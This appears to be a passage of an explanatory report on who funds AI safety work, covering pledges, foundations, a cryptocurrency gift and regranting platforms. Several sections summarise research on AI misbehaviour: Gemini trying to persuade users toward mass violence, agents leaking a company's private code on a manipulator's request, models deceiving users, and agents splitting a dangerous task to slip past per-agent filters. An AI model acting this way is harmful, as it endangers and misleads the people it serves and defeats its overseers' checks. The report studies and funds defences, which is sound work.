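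Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company and pledges 10% of the personal proceeds. If the company sells for $50 million, the founder receives $10 million before tax and owes $1 million to charity. If the company fails, the founder owes nothing. A founder can make this pledge with little immediate sacrifice while the shares are hard to sell, but cannot easily back out after selling them.

Pledges without legal force have a poor record. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a moral commitment by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis of the 2010 signatories, which found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living ones who had done so. Of 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the pledge. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, but *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026)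 reports that their pledge is voluntary and can be revoked.

### Money pledged, given and guided by research

According to Founders Pledge, its members have promised more than $11.5 billion and given over $1.5 billion. Many have not yet sold their companies, so the gap does not mean that they are breaking their promises. Some will never sell, so part of the $11.5 billion will probably never reach a charity. Later Founders Pledge publications give higher figures for the amount given, with over $1.7 billion in *Impact Summary* (2026) and over $2 billion in *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*.

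The pledge fixes how much a member gives but lets them choose the charities. Founders Pledge reports that members contributed $359 million in 2025 and that it helped them make $297 million in grants. Its own recommendations received $196 million, equal to about two thirds of those grants. Since its founding, they have received $493 million, less than 30% of the $1.7 billion that members have given. Its researchers seem to be gaining influence, but members still give a lot of money to charities they choose for other reasons.

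Some members want to do more themselves after receiving advice. Gal Podjarny told Founders Pledge that its questions had shown the need for close involvement in projects, and then set up a separate foundation. That may be good for the member, but it means the researchers no longer guide later grants.

Founders Pledge says that each dollar donated for its work in 2025 helped move $31.10 to charity. It spent $11.6 million that year, according to its *Our Impact Model*, so the ratio is close to members' contributions divided by running costs. The ratio includes money that members would have given anyway. If that were half the total, the figure would be about $15.50. The legal pledge is some reason to credit Founders Pledge with more, because it may hold people to a promise they would otherwise forget. But people who sign such a pledge are probably already more generous than most.

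### What Founders Pledge recommends on AI

Founders Pledge supports AI safety mainly through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also pays for work on nuclear war. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million. At least $200,000 came from members, and the fund supplied the rest.

| Organisation | Grant | What it pays for |
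|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for European regulators |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A team that works on similar manipulation tests |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polls and press work in support of AI safety policy in Britain |
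| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing the results of AI tests |

Sammy Martin, the researcher who wrote the report, looked for urgent gaps that small grants could fill. On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office was due to gain powers to enforce rules on frontier AI, but it lacked the capacity to test for manipulation. FAR.AI and Apart Research needed money before that date. The EvalEval grant addressed a related problem. Two groups can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because nobody recorded the conditions.

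The case for FAR.AI has the clearest evidence. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After they told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

The British grant is riskier. Martin argues that support for the UK AI Security Institute has weakened and that defending it now would cost far less than rebuilding it later. That is plausible, but if the institute survives, it will be hard to tell whether a $100,000 campaign made any difference. The effect of Future Matters is also hard to judge, because better coordination produces few measurable results. Two other organisations had handed it their international groups, which at least suggests that people in the field thought the groups were worth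 keeping.

The five grants are small for Founders Pledge, totalling about 1% of what its recommendations received in an average six months of 2025. Its largest grant ever to a recommended group was $23 million, to DEPLOY/US, an American climate organisation. The AI grants are small partly because of members' preferences and partly because its researchers also recommend work on climate change and global health. Martin has promised further reports, including one on how advanced AI could help reduce the risks it creates.

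### Where a founder might give $1 million

Suppose the founder from the earlier example now owes $1 million to charity and is worried about AI. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund would be a simple choice, and the gift would roughly equal the fund's total spending on AI in the first half of 2026. The gift might pay for several grants the fund couldn't otherwise afford. But the fund might also spend some of the money on nuclear risks, and after five grants, the next AI projects it could fund might be weaker.

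At Longview, the same $1 million would equal 5% of what the Frontier AI Fund raised in its first nine months, and all of it would fund work on AI. If the founder expected to give more than that every year, Longview would also offer its full advice and a choice of individual grants. Its larger AI team can investigate subjects such as the theft of AI models in more depth. The founder could follow Longview's recommendations and still fulfil the exit pledge, which leaves the choice of charity open.

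The choice between the two advisers depends mainly on how certain the founder is about funding AI safety. Someone who might prefer climate or health work after seeing the evidence would learn more from Founders Pledge. Someone already convinced about AI should probably use Longview, if they are content with private reports. Either way, they should ask who else might fund the same organization. FAR.AI, for example, has received money from both advisers and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so another gift might partly displace someone else's.

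### Privacy and independence

Longview's public reporting is shrinking as its grants grow. In 2026 it stopped accepting donations to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had given over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors. According to the *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview will publish one last report on the fund. Longview sends the Frontier AI Fund's report only to people who might give more than $100,000.

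Longview argues that privacy lets it support confidential projects and ambitious ones that may well fail. This is a good reason to hide some grants, such as those for sensitive security work, but a weaker one for hiding how accurate its staff's predictions are, because Longview could publish that without naming anyone. Secrecy also makes displacement more likely, since other funders may not know that a project already has money. Founders Pledge shares more about its AI grants, including names, sums and reasons, though most of its members' other gifts remain private.

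Critics can also object that Longview's advice brings in new money but not new opinions. One of the two people who made its AI grants in early 2025, Aidan O'Gara, had come from three research groups within the AI safety community, and Coefficient Giving pays many of Longview's expenses. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* disagrees, arguing that Longview vets projects independently and finds new donors, so grantees rely less on a few funders and some can accept money for the first time. For example, a policy group that cannot take foreign money may need a donor from its own country.

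That answers the worry about money better than the worry about judgement. Longview tells clients to look for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, or that need a donor from a particular place. The advice is sensible, and Longview thinks such gifts can do several times as much good as more money from existing donors. But it also means Longview's staff plan around the largest funder's choices. A new client may keep a grantee running if that funder withdraws, but is less likely to hear about a project that everyone in the same circle has overlooked.

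## Schmidt Sciences and the funding of AI safety as academic science

Unlike Longview and Founders Pledge, which advise other donors on where to give, Schmidt Sciences gives away its founders' money, and most of its safety grants go to university researchers. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded the nonprofit in 2024 to support research in AI, astrophysics, biology, climate and space, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

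Safety is a small part of Schmidt Sciences' work on AI. Its AI2050 fellowships support research on how AI could greatly benefit humanity by 2050. In November 2025 it awarded more than $18 million in these fellowships to 28 academics, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). The first round of its safety programme came to $10 million. The two programmes are not strictly separate, since Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks and Roger Grosse, who are all known for work on AI safety, under AI2050. Schmidt Sciences accounts for about 1% of the AI safety giving that Manifund expects in 2026.

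### Eric Schmidt's interests in AI

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was one of Anthropic's first investors. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged the American government to spend far more on AI and stay ahead of China. When Schmidt Sciences announced the 2025 fellowships, he called AI "underhyped". At the launch of the safety programme, he warned that AI systems might act against human interests but thought research could prevent this.

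The programme's aims fit these views, since Schmidt Sciences wants both to control the risks of advanced AI and to make it trustworthy enough to use. Unlike Tallinn, who funds campaigns for legal limits on AI, Schmidt Sciences excludes research that aims to promote a particular policy or law. A grantee can show that a model is unsafe but cannot use the grant to argue for banning it.

### The calls for proposals

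| Call | Date | Size of each award | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Announced February 2025 | About $370,000 on average | How can researchers test whether a language model is safe? |
| Inference-time compute | Applications by April 2025 | Up to $500,000 | What changes when models reason at length before answering? |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Applications by May 2026 | Up to $1M, or $1M to over $5M | Why do models that behave well in tests fail elsewhere? |
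| Interpretability pilot | Applications by May 2026 | $300,000 to $1M | Can researchers detect and correct deception by models? |
| Multi-agent safety | Applications by August 2026 | Tiers of $300,000 and $1M | What can go wrong when agents with different owners interact? |

The first round funded 27 projects. Recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about the technology. Grantees could also use computers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and query OpenAI's models without paying the usual fees.

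The second call concerned inference-time compute, the computing that a model uses while it works out an answer. Models that reason in this way write out intermediate steps, which people might monitor for signs of bad intentions. Such monitoring only works if the steps reflect how the model reaches its answer, and *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited applicants to study when they do. Schmidt Sciences chose 20 projects, including one on whether monitoring the steps would significantly improve safety. If all 20 received the maximum, they cost another $10 million. Manifund's figure of $10 million for 2025 matches the first round alone, so it may be too low.

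The main 2026 call allowed much larger projects. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in awards above $1 million, and a single award of $5 million would equal half the first round. Its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), compares current AI development to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour results. The agenda has three aims:

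- Explain why models learn goals that differ from what their developers wanted, and find early signs of it during training.
- Develop tests that predict behaviour in real use, and training methods that change what a model has learned as well as what it says.
- Find ways for people to supervise systems that are more capable than they are, and study the risks from groups of interacting systems.

Schmidt Sciences promised decisions by summer 2026 but gave no total budget. If it spends the $20 million that Manifund expects, it could fund four awards of $5 million or 20 of $1 million. On 18 September its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, still listed only the 47 projects from the first two rounds.

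Two smaller calls cover narrower subjects. The interpretability pilot, which Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) summarises, is for methods that detect when a model knowingly misleads users and steer it towards the truth. The multi-agent safety call offers up to $10 million in total from several partners, including ARIA, a British government research agency, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Schmidt Sciences runs this call and expects to announce decisions in autumn 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. One concern is that agents could divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts that a safety filter on each agent would not catch.

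### Choosing and paying the researchers

Universities, nonprofits and national laboratories anywhere in the world can apply. Companies may join a project but cannot lead one. In the 2025 call on inference-time compute, applicants first sent an outline of up to 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences invited some of them to write a full proposal. In the main 2026 call, staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with the agenda. They also want to know what the field would learn if the project failed.

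The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger competition with a similar first stage. It received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Such help takes more staff time, but it can save a good idea from rejection when the researcher is new to safety and cannot yet explain why the work matters. Schmidt Sciences holds webinars for applicants, which offer less individual help.

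Schmidt Sciences is also one of the British fund's backers and contributed to the AI Safety Fund run by the Frontier Model Forum. According to Schmidt Sciences, Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University received money in its first round and sit on the British fund's advisory board. The British fund also supports LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded.

Schmidt Sciences pays most multi-year awards as a series of one-year gifts. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a simple gift letter usually means less paperwork than a grant contract, but each later payment depends on progress. The money can pay for doctoral students, software engineers, conferences and equipment. At most 10% of an award can go to the university's general costs, which leaves at least $900,000 of a $1 million award for research. American universities often charge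 federal agencies over 50% on top of direct costs, which would leave less than $670,000. The cap therefore directs more of Schmidt Sciences' money to research, provided that the university is willing to cover the rest of its general costs.

### Testing whether agents are reliable

Narayanan's project appears to be "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Engineers use "five nines" for a system that works 99.999% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They wanted to measure how dependable an agent is separately from how often it succeeds.

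They gave each agent the same task five times. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were.

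Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on general research tasks. Newer models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but were still inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

Doing the research in public also helped to correct it. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Four readers then found a mistake in how an early version of the paper stated the consistency calculation. A company doing the same research privately would have had fewer people to catch such mistakes.

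### Testing whether agents are safe

Another first-round project, at Carnegie Mellon, set out to measure and reduce the harm that AI agents do when they work with people. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) contains 356 tasks set in a sealed copy of an office computer system. The agents could use a browser, files and a messaging program, and some of the simulated colleagues tried to manipulate them. In one task, several models made a company's private code public because a fired employee asked them to.

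The team tested seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the runs in which it reached the dangerous part of the task, and o3-mini did so in 73%. Another AI model judged each run, and these figures are probably too low. When two people checked a sample of GPT-4o's runs, they rated 72% unsafe, while the AI judge rated 36% unsafe. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the tasks and the finding about AI judges are now more useful than the percentages. The paper recommends ways to reduce the harm but does not test them.

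It is hard to say how much either project depended on Schmidt Sciences, because both had other funders. DARPA, the American military research agency, also funded the Carnegie Mellon work. The Princeton team thanked five funders, including Coefficient Giving, which therefore supports some of the same academics as Schmidt Sciences.

### Why fund safety through universities?

Like Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences believes that companies have weak incentives to invest in safety. It thinks this is especially true of basic research that may take years to produce results, so it wants to pay academics and nonprofits to do that research, much as governments pay for basic science that no company would fund.

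Universities also offer things that a nonprofit laboratory would take years to build. A professor who takes up the subject can train students in it for decades. Those students have supervisors and colleagues, which many of the Long-Term Future Fund's independent researchers lacked. Papers at ordinary computer science conferences show other scientists that safety is a respectable subject. Musk's 2015 gift funded academic grants for the same reasons. Some of the relevant knowledge comes from other disciplines. Economists, for example, have long studied how an employer can supervise a worker who knows more about the job.

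This argument is strongest for professors who would otherwise have worked on something else. The awardees include some of these professors, but also people who already worked on AI safety, such as Owain Evans, David Krueger and two researchers at FAR.AI. A grant to someone already in the field may well produce good research, but it does little to enlarge the field.

The awards are also too short to cover a new researcher's full doctoral training. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more, while the longest award lasts three and only the first year of funding is certain. A professor who takes on a doctoral student therefore needs another source of money for the later years. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance for a postdoctoral researcher if the university is legally required to have the money first.

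### Speed, access and relabelled research

In 2025, Schmidt Sciences tried to answer the most common objection to academic research on AI, that it is too slow, with short outlines and projects of 12 to 18 months. The first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper came out five months after the first awards, and the Princeton one after a year. Both teams could add newer models later because they had built tests that anyone can rerun. This suggests that universities can keep up when they develop methods, but less so when they study the faults of one model. The three-year projects in the 2026 call are riskier because Schmidt Sciences cannot know which kinds of AI will matter when they end.

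Access to computing power and models is a harder problem. Few universities can afford the computing power that companies use, so Schmidt Sciences offers its own computers, software engineers and credits for using companies' models. Credits are enough for work like the two projects on agents, which only needed to observe what the models did. But many questions in the research agenda concern how training shapes a model's goals, and researchers cannot answer those by sending the model questions. Academics can train smaller models themselves or study models whose developers have published the parameters, but the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

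Credits also make researchers rely on the companies they study. OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton team computing credits for tests that included their models. There is no sign that this softened the results, since the team found similar weaknesses at all three companies whose models it tested. Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, has a closer connection. Carnegie Mellon University describes his project as a study of why attacks written for one AI model also work on others. Its findings could reflect as badly on OpenAI as on its competitors.

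The third objection is that academics may describe their existing research as safety work to get the money. Schmidt Sciences has become stricter about this. In 2026 it warned applicants that it would probably reject a new test unless they could explain why it measures what they claim. For the joint call on multi-agent safety, its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* rules out projects that mainly improve an AI system's performance, "regardless of framing". It also excludes simple games that reveal little about real agents.

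The US National Science Foundation handled the problem differently when it awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI. According to NSF, those projects must design systems with precise safety limits and test them rigorously. This requirement makes it harder to relabel unrelated work as safety research. But it suits a robot that must not hit anyone better than a chatbot that might deceive its users, because nobody can yet define deception precisely enough to set such a limit. Schmidt Sciences' broader questions cover deception by chatbots but leave more to the reviewers' judgement.

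A project that reuses an old method can be more than relabelled earlier work. One project in the first round applies adaptive stress testing, which searches automatically for the most likely ways a system could fail, to language models. Engineers originally developed the technique to test collision avoidance software for aircraft. The project will contribute to AI safety if it finds dangerous failures that existing tests of language models miss.

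## Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute and other cryptocurrency money

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens worth about 1,400 times the institute's income in 2020, a year in which it paid no salaries. He gave them all at once and without conditions, whereas Schmidt Sciences pays most of its multi-year awards one year at a time so that it can stop if a project disappoints.

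### How Buterin got the tokens and gave them away

Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency address can send tokens to it without the owner's consent. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*, the developers of at least three dog-themed tokens sent half of each token's supply to Buterin's public address. These were meme coins, which start as jokes and are bought mainly in the hope that the price will rise. The developers of one of them, Shiba Inu (SHIB), assumed Buterin would not sell, and they could then advertise that a founder of Ethereum owned half of the supply.

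Buterin kept the key to that address offline, so retrieving the tokens took some effort. DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* describes how he bought a $200 laptop, created a new address and moved his other funds there first. CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, from March 2026, describes how he also phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from his closet, which he added to another number in his backpack.

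On 12 May 2021, Buterin sold some dog-themed tokens for ether and began donating. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* lists 13,292 ether for GiveWell, worth about $50 million, and 1,050 for MIRI. Days earlier, members of a Facebook group for effective altruists had discussed how to suggest such gifts to him, and one had tried to reach Buterin's father. Greg Colbourn, who started the discussion, was not sure that it had made any difference.

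Buterin gave away far more in SHIB. He sent 50.7 trillion tokens, about 5% of the supply, to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. According to DL News, he destroyed another 40% by sending it to an address that nobody can use. About 5% of the supply remains unaccounted for, which fits his later statement that CryptoRelief and the Future of Life Institute received equal shares. The institute had shown him a plan covering all the main existential risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning.

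### Why the tokens sold for less than their paper value

CryptoRelief's share was worth $1.02 billion at the market price, but that price applied only to small trades, and there were few buyers for trillions of tokens. Buterin thought that selling even $1 million worth would crash the price. He expected the institute to raise only $10 million to $25 million.

Buterin's guess was reasonable given how automated exchanges work, including the one he had used for earlier sales. Traders on such an exchange swap tokens for dollars from a shared pool, and a formula keeps the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant. Suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens and $20 million, so the price is $0.00002 per token. If someone sells 50 trillion tokens at once, worth $1 billion at that price, the pool then holds 51 trillion tokens. Its dollars must fall to $20 million ÷ 51, or about $0.4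 million, so the seller gets only about $19.6 million.

Selling slowly raises much more money if buyers keep coming. In the same pool, a sale of 0.1 trillion tokens raises $1.82 million, or 91% of its paper value. If buyers restored the pool after every sale, 500 such sales would raise about $909 million. In practice, buyers may not return at the old price, especially if they know that a charity still has trillions of tokens to sell. Fortune (2021) reported that analysts thought the donation might make the market for SHIB more volatile.

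CryptoRelief sold its tokens through Wintermute, a British trading firm that offered to do the work at cost. Wintermute sold them in several batches on different exchanges and raised $464 million, about 45% of their original paper value. Wintermute's chief executive had expected to recover at most half. Buterin later said that the institute had raised roughly $500 million from its share. Neither his account nor DL News names the firm that sold the institute's tokens.

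### Reconciling the figures

ProPublica's summary of the institute's tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*, shows contributions of $670.5 million in 2021. Almost all of this must be Buterin's gift, since the institute had never before received more than about $3.3 million in a year. This is well below the $1.02 billion for CryptoRelief's equal share, perhaps because the institute valued its tokens at a lower price.

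The institute also reported losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Subtracting them from the contributions leaves about $547 million. It lost another $90 million on asset sales in 2022. The total raised was about $457 million if those losses also came from donated tokens, or closer to $547 million if they came from investments bought with the proceeds. Buterin's estimate of $500 million lies between the two.

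The "$1 billion AI war chest" in CoinDesk's headline is misleading. The Future of Life Institute and CryptoRelief together raised roughly $1 billion, and CryptoRelief's half went to health care and pandemic research.

The institute did well to sell its SHIB. The price shown beside a 2026 repost of CoinDesk's article is about $0.000006, some 70% below the price used for the $1.02 billion valuation. Selling when it did also protected the institute from the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Even so, its net assets fell in 2022 by about $61 million more than its reported income and spending explain, possibly because investments lost value before it sold them or gave them away.

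### Where the half billion went

The institute's net assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. It reported $379 million of expenses in 2022, but much of this was a transfer to organisations under the same leadership. The Lightcone Foundation, which has no connection with Habryka's Lightcone Commons, received $162.6 million. The Future of Life Foundation received $25 million, according to Cause IQ. The remaining $191 million or so included the institute's other grants and its running costs.

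The Lightcone Foundation is now the institute's main reserve. Its 2022 tax filing, as presented by Siviq, shows that it held $147.7 million at the end of the year. Most of this was in publicly traded securities, with about $12 million in private companies and $6 million in hedge funds. The foundation had also put $10 million into a donor-advised fund.

Money returning from the Lightcone Foundation makes the Future of Life Institute look like a successful fundraiser. Kindora, a grants database, lists a $21.05 million gift from the foundation and dates it to 2026, but the institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record the same sum as a gift of investments in 2024. Other contributions that year totaled under $90,000. In 2025, the institute received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation and about $37,000 from everyone else, according to its *Financial Statements*.

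| Year | Total spending | Grants to charities | Marketing and communications | Staff pay | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.3M | $9.2M | $1.0M | $2.6M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $17.4M | $7.3M | $1.9M | $3.6M | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $46.2M | $26.7M | $5.8M | $5.0M | $4.3M |

The $4.3 million at the end of 2025 would cover about five weeks of spending at that year's rate, so the institute depends on the Lightcone Foundation's reserve. Subtracting the foundation's known later payments, including another $8.5 million for a donor-advised fund, from its 2022 balance leaves roughly $73 million. This estimate leaves out investment gains since 2022, which may make the true figure much higher, and any other grants, which would reduce it.

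The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment. Endowments commonly pay out about 5% a year so that they can last indefinitely. At that rate, the institute would need about $900 million to support the $45 million it drew in 2025, and the tokens were worth less than that on paper when it received them. It is therefore spending the money down, which makes sense if the next few years will decide how AI develops, as the institute believes. But it will need other donors to keep working at this scale.

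### From research grants to public campaigns

The institute used some of the gift to fund research, as it had begun doing with Musk's money in 2015. It created fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential risk from AI. According to Kindora, the institute's grants have also supported AI governance, technical safety and research on nuclear war. It has also helped fund some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, in which Tallinn had a role with both organizations because he sits on the institute's board.

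The Future of Life Institute's spending on marketing and communications rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025, from about 6% of its budget to more than 12%. The institute grades AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in summer 2026. The other recent projects on its home page are the Pro-Human Assembly, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human, all of which it classes as communications. It has also worked with influencers to warn about superintelligence, according to TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

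Grants to other charities have grown too, reaching $26.7 million in 2025. That was 58% of spending, a slightly larger share than in 2023. It was also more than twice the cost of Schmidt Sciences' first safety round, though not all of the money was necessarily for AI. The accounts do not list the recipients, so it is unclear how much went to research and how much to other groups' campaigns. The institute clearly communicates far more than it used to, but the accounts do not show that it has stopped funding others.

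### Buterin's objections

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that the institute had gone through an "internal pivot" to cultural and political action, which was quite different from its original approach. He said the institute had justified the change by arguing that AI was advancing rapidly and that someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. He had raised his concerns with the institute several times before making them public.

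One of his objections concerns biological weapons. The institute has favoured safeguards that make AI models and DNA synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Buterin called this "very fragile", because users can trick a model or retrain it to remove the safeguards. He feared that supporters of this approach would want to ban open-source AI, and then back one supposedly good company to dominate the world. He also argued that governments exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies can be a source of the danger.

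The worry about open-source models is reasonable, since a safeguard inside a model does little once anyone can download and alter the model. The institute's record gives less support to the fear of one dominant company, since its 2025 statement against superintelligence applied to every company. Buterin praised the institute's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and he was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it brought together people from different political camps and countries.

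CoinDesk reported in its headline that Buterin regrets the gift, but the statements it quotes are more mixed. He has continued to make the broader argument, writing in December 2026 that safety should not depend on one laboratory gaining a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

### Freedom from donors and from their questions

The gift has given the institute unusual freedom. It reported no spending on fundraising in 2025. It can refuse money from governments and from any company trying to build general AI, and its *Finances* page currently names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. In 2023 it could call for a six-month pause without worrying that an offended donor would leave it unable to pay its staff. The money helped the institute campaign for unpopular measures on a larger scale, but it does not explain why the institute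 wanted a pause, since its founders had worried about AI for years.

The same freedom means that nobody outside the institute can easily make it change its strategy. Coefficient Giving can decline to renew a grant if it disagrees with a grantee's new strategy, but Buterin could only complain. The institute says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his criticism in 2026 suggests this is true.

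The Lightcone Foundation is a weak substitute for an outside donor because people who run the institute help decide how much money it gets. In 2022 the foundation's four board members were Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Tallinn, all of whom also held posts at the institute. The foundation counted only one of them as independent. Aguirre is now the institute's executive director and still sits on the foundation's board.

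Some checks on the institute remain. An outside auditor examined its 2025 accounts and found that they fairly presented its finances. The accounts disclose that the institute paid one board member $333,185 in consulting fees and a second board member $470,826 through its payroll. The institute also has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But a financial audit doesn't assess whether the institute's $5.8 million of marketing changed anyone's mind. Journalists have sometimes questioned the institute's decisions, such as its 2022 offer of a grant to a Swedish foundation.

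The institute has said it wants more varied sources of money, but it has made little progress. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* put income from individual and new donors at $85,000 in 2024, about half a percent of the institute's spending. A charity with a large reserve has little need to persuade new donors, and they may prefer a charity that needs their money more.

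A large, sudden gift can also be hard to spend well. CryptoRelief had an urgent task and clear beneficiaries, but by early 2023 only $58 million of its $464 million had reached charities in India, partly because of India's strict rules on foreign donations. It had returned another $100 million to Buterin, who used it for pandemic research. The Future of Life Institute solved the problem by moving much of its money to related organisations, which gave it time to choose its grants but made the money harder for outsiders to trace.

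### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also pays for its work from a pool of assets, but it invests in companies as well as making grants. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The entry does not name the original donors. Investments in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds help explain its later wealth.

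It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes three main concerns:

- Malevolent or fanatical people could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Macroscopic looks to controls on computing power and better security at AI companies as ways to stop them.
- AI systems might themselves be capable of suffering. Macroscopic has supported a programme at New York University that studies the moral status of animals and AI.
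- Advanced AI systems acting for different people or countries could get into destructive conflicts.

Some of Macroscopic's largest known grants have gone to the last concern. Suppose two companies let AI agents negotiate a contract that would benefit both. If each agent has learned to make a tough demand and never back down, they may reach no deal, even though both are doing what their owners trained them to do. The same kind of failure between armed states could start a war. Macroscopic committed $15 million in 2021 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on this problem, and $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Few other funders had shown much interest in the subject at the time, so these grants probably shaped it more than the same sums would have shaped a more popular field.

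The $100 million Macroscopic plans for 2026 probably overstates its giving to AI safety. Its profile on the jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, describes spending up to $100 million a year on grants and investments combined, including for animal welfare. Investments, unlike grants, can earn money back.

Spending at that rate would have used up the $200 million from 2022 in two years, so the plan suggests that Macroscopic has since made large gains or found new donors. If much of the gain came from its Anthropic shares, it faces a problem like the institute's in 2021. Anthropic's shares have far more buyers than SHIB did, so Macroscopic could sell a large holding with much less effect on the price. But it would still lose money if AI companies fell in value before it sold, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and other grantees might then need another funder.

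## Regranting, impact certificates and shared funding platforms

Small leadership teams decide how the Future of Life Institute and Macroscopic spend their money. Other funders spread these decisions across many people, hoping to draw on knowledge that a small staff couldn't have. Some give experts their own grantmaking budgets, and others let investors bet on which projects will succeed. The newest attempt, Lightcone Commons, lets donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all want to support.

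### Manifund's regrantors

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a person, the regrantor, who decides alone which grants to make. The FTX Future Fund used this method before FTX collapsed. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market site Manifold Markets, revived it in 2023 through a new nonprofit, Manifund. A single donor funded the first round.

Applicants post their proposals on Manifund's public website, where anyone can comment. A regrantor who likes a proposal offers money, usually with a short explanation, and the grant can go out within days. Regrantors can also look for projects themselves. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000.

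Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. Regrantors supplied only part of this, because other donors also give to projects on the site and some funds make their payments through Manifund. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began. In the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million.

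About half of those 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, while the ten largest accounted for more than 40% of the money. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research programme, made 38 grants averaging less than $6,000, several of them for travel to conferences. Although the programme gives many people a say, Nanda and Joel Becker, who works at the AI testing group METR, together directed about 40% of the money.

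Chen worried at the launch that regrantors might leave their budgets unspent, and the first grants came more slowly than he expected. In the latest cycle, regrantors used almost all of the $2.1 million available. In 2023, Chen and his wife, who was writing most of the site's code, each had a budget of $50,000. One critic thought this looked corrupt because Chen's wife had little grantmaking experience. She agreed that it looked bad but said that making grants had helped her improve the site, and that the money would otherwise have stayed in a bank account. Another commenter replied that $10,000 would have been enough to test the software.

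### Three grants and what followed

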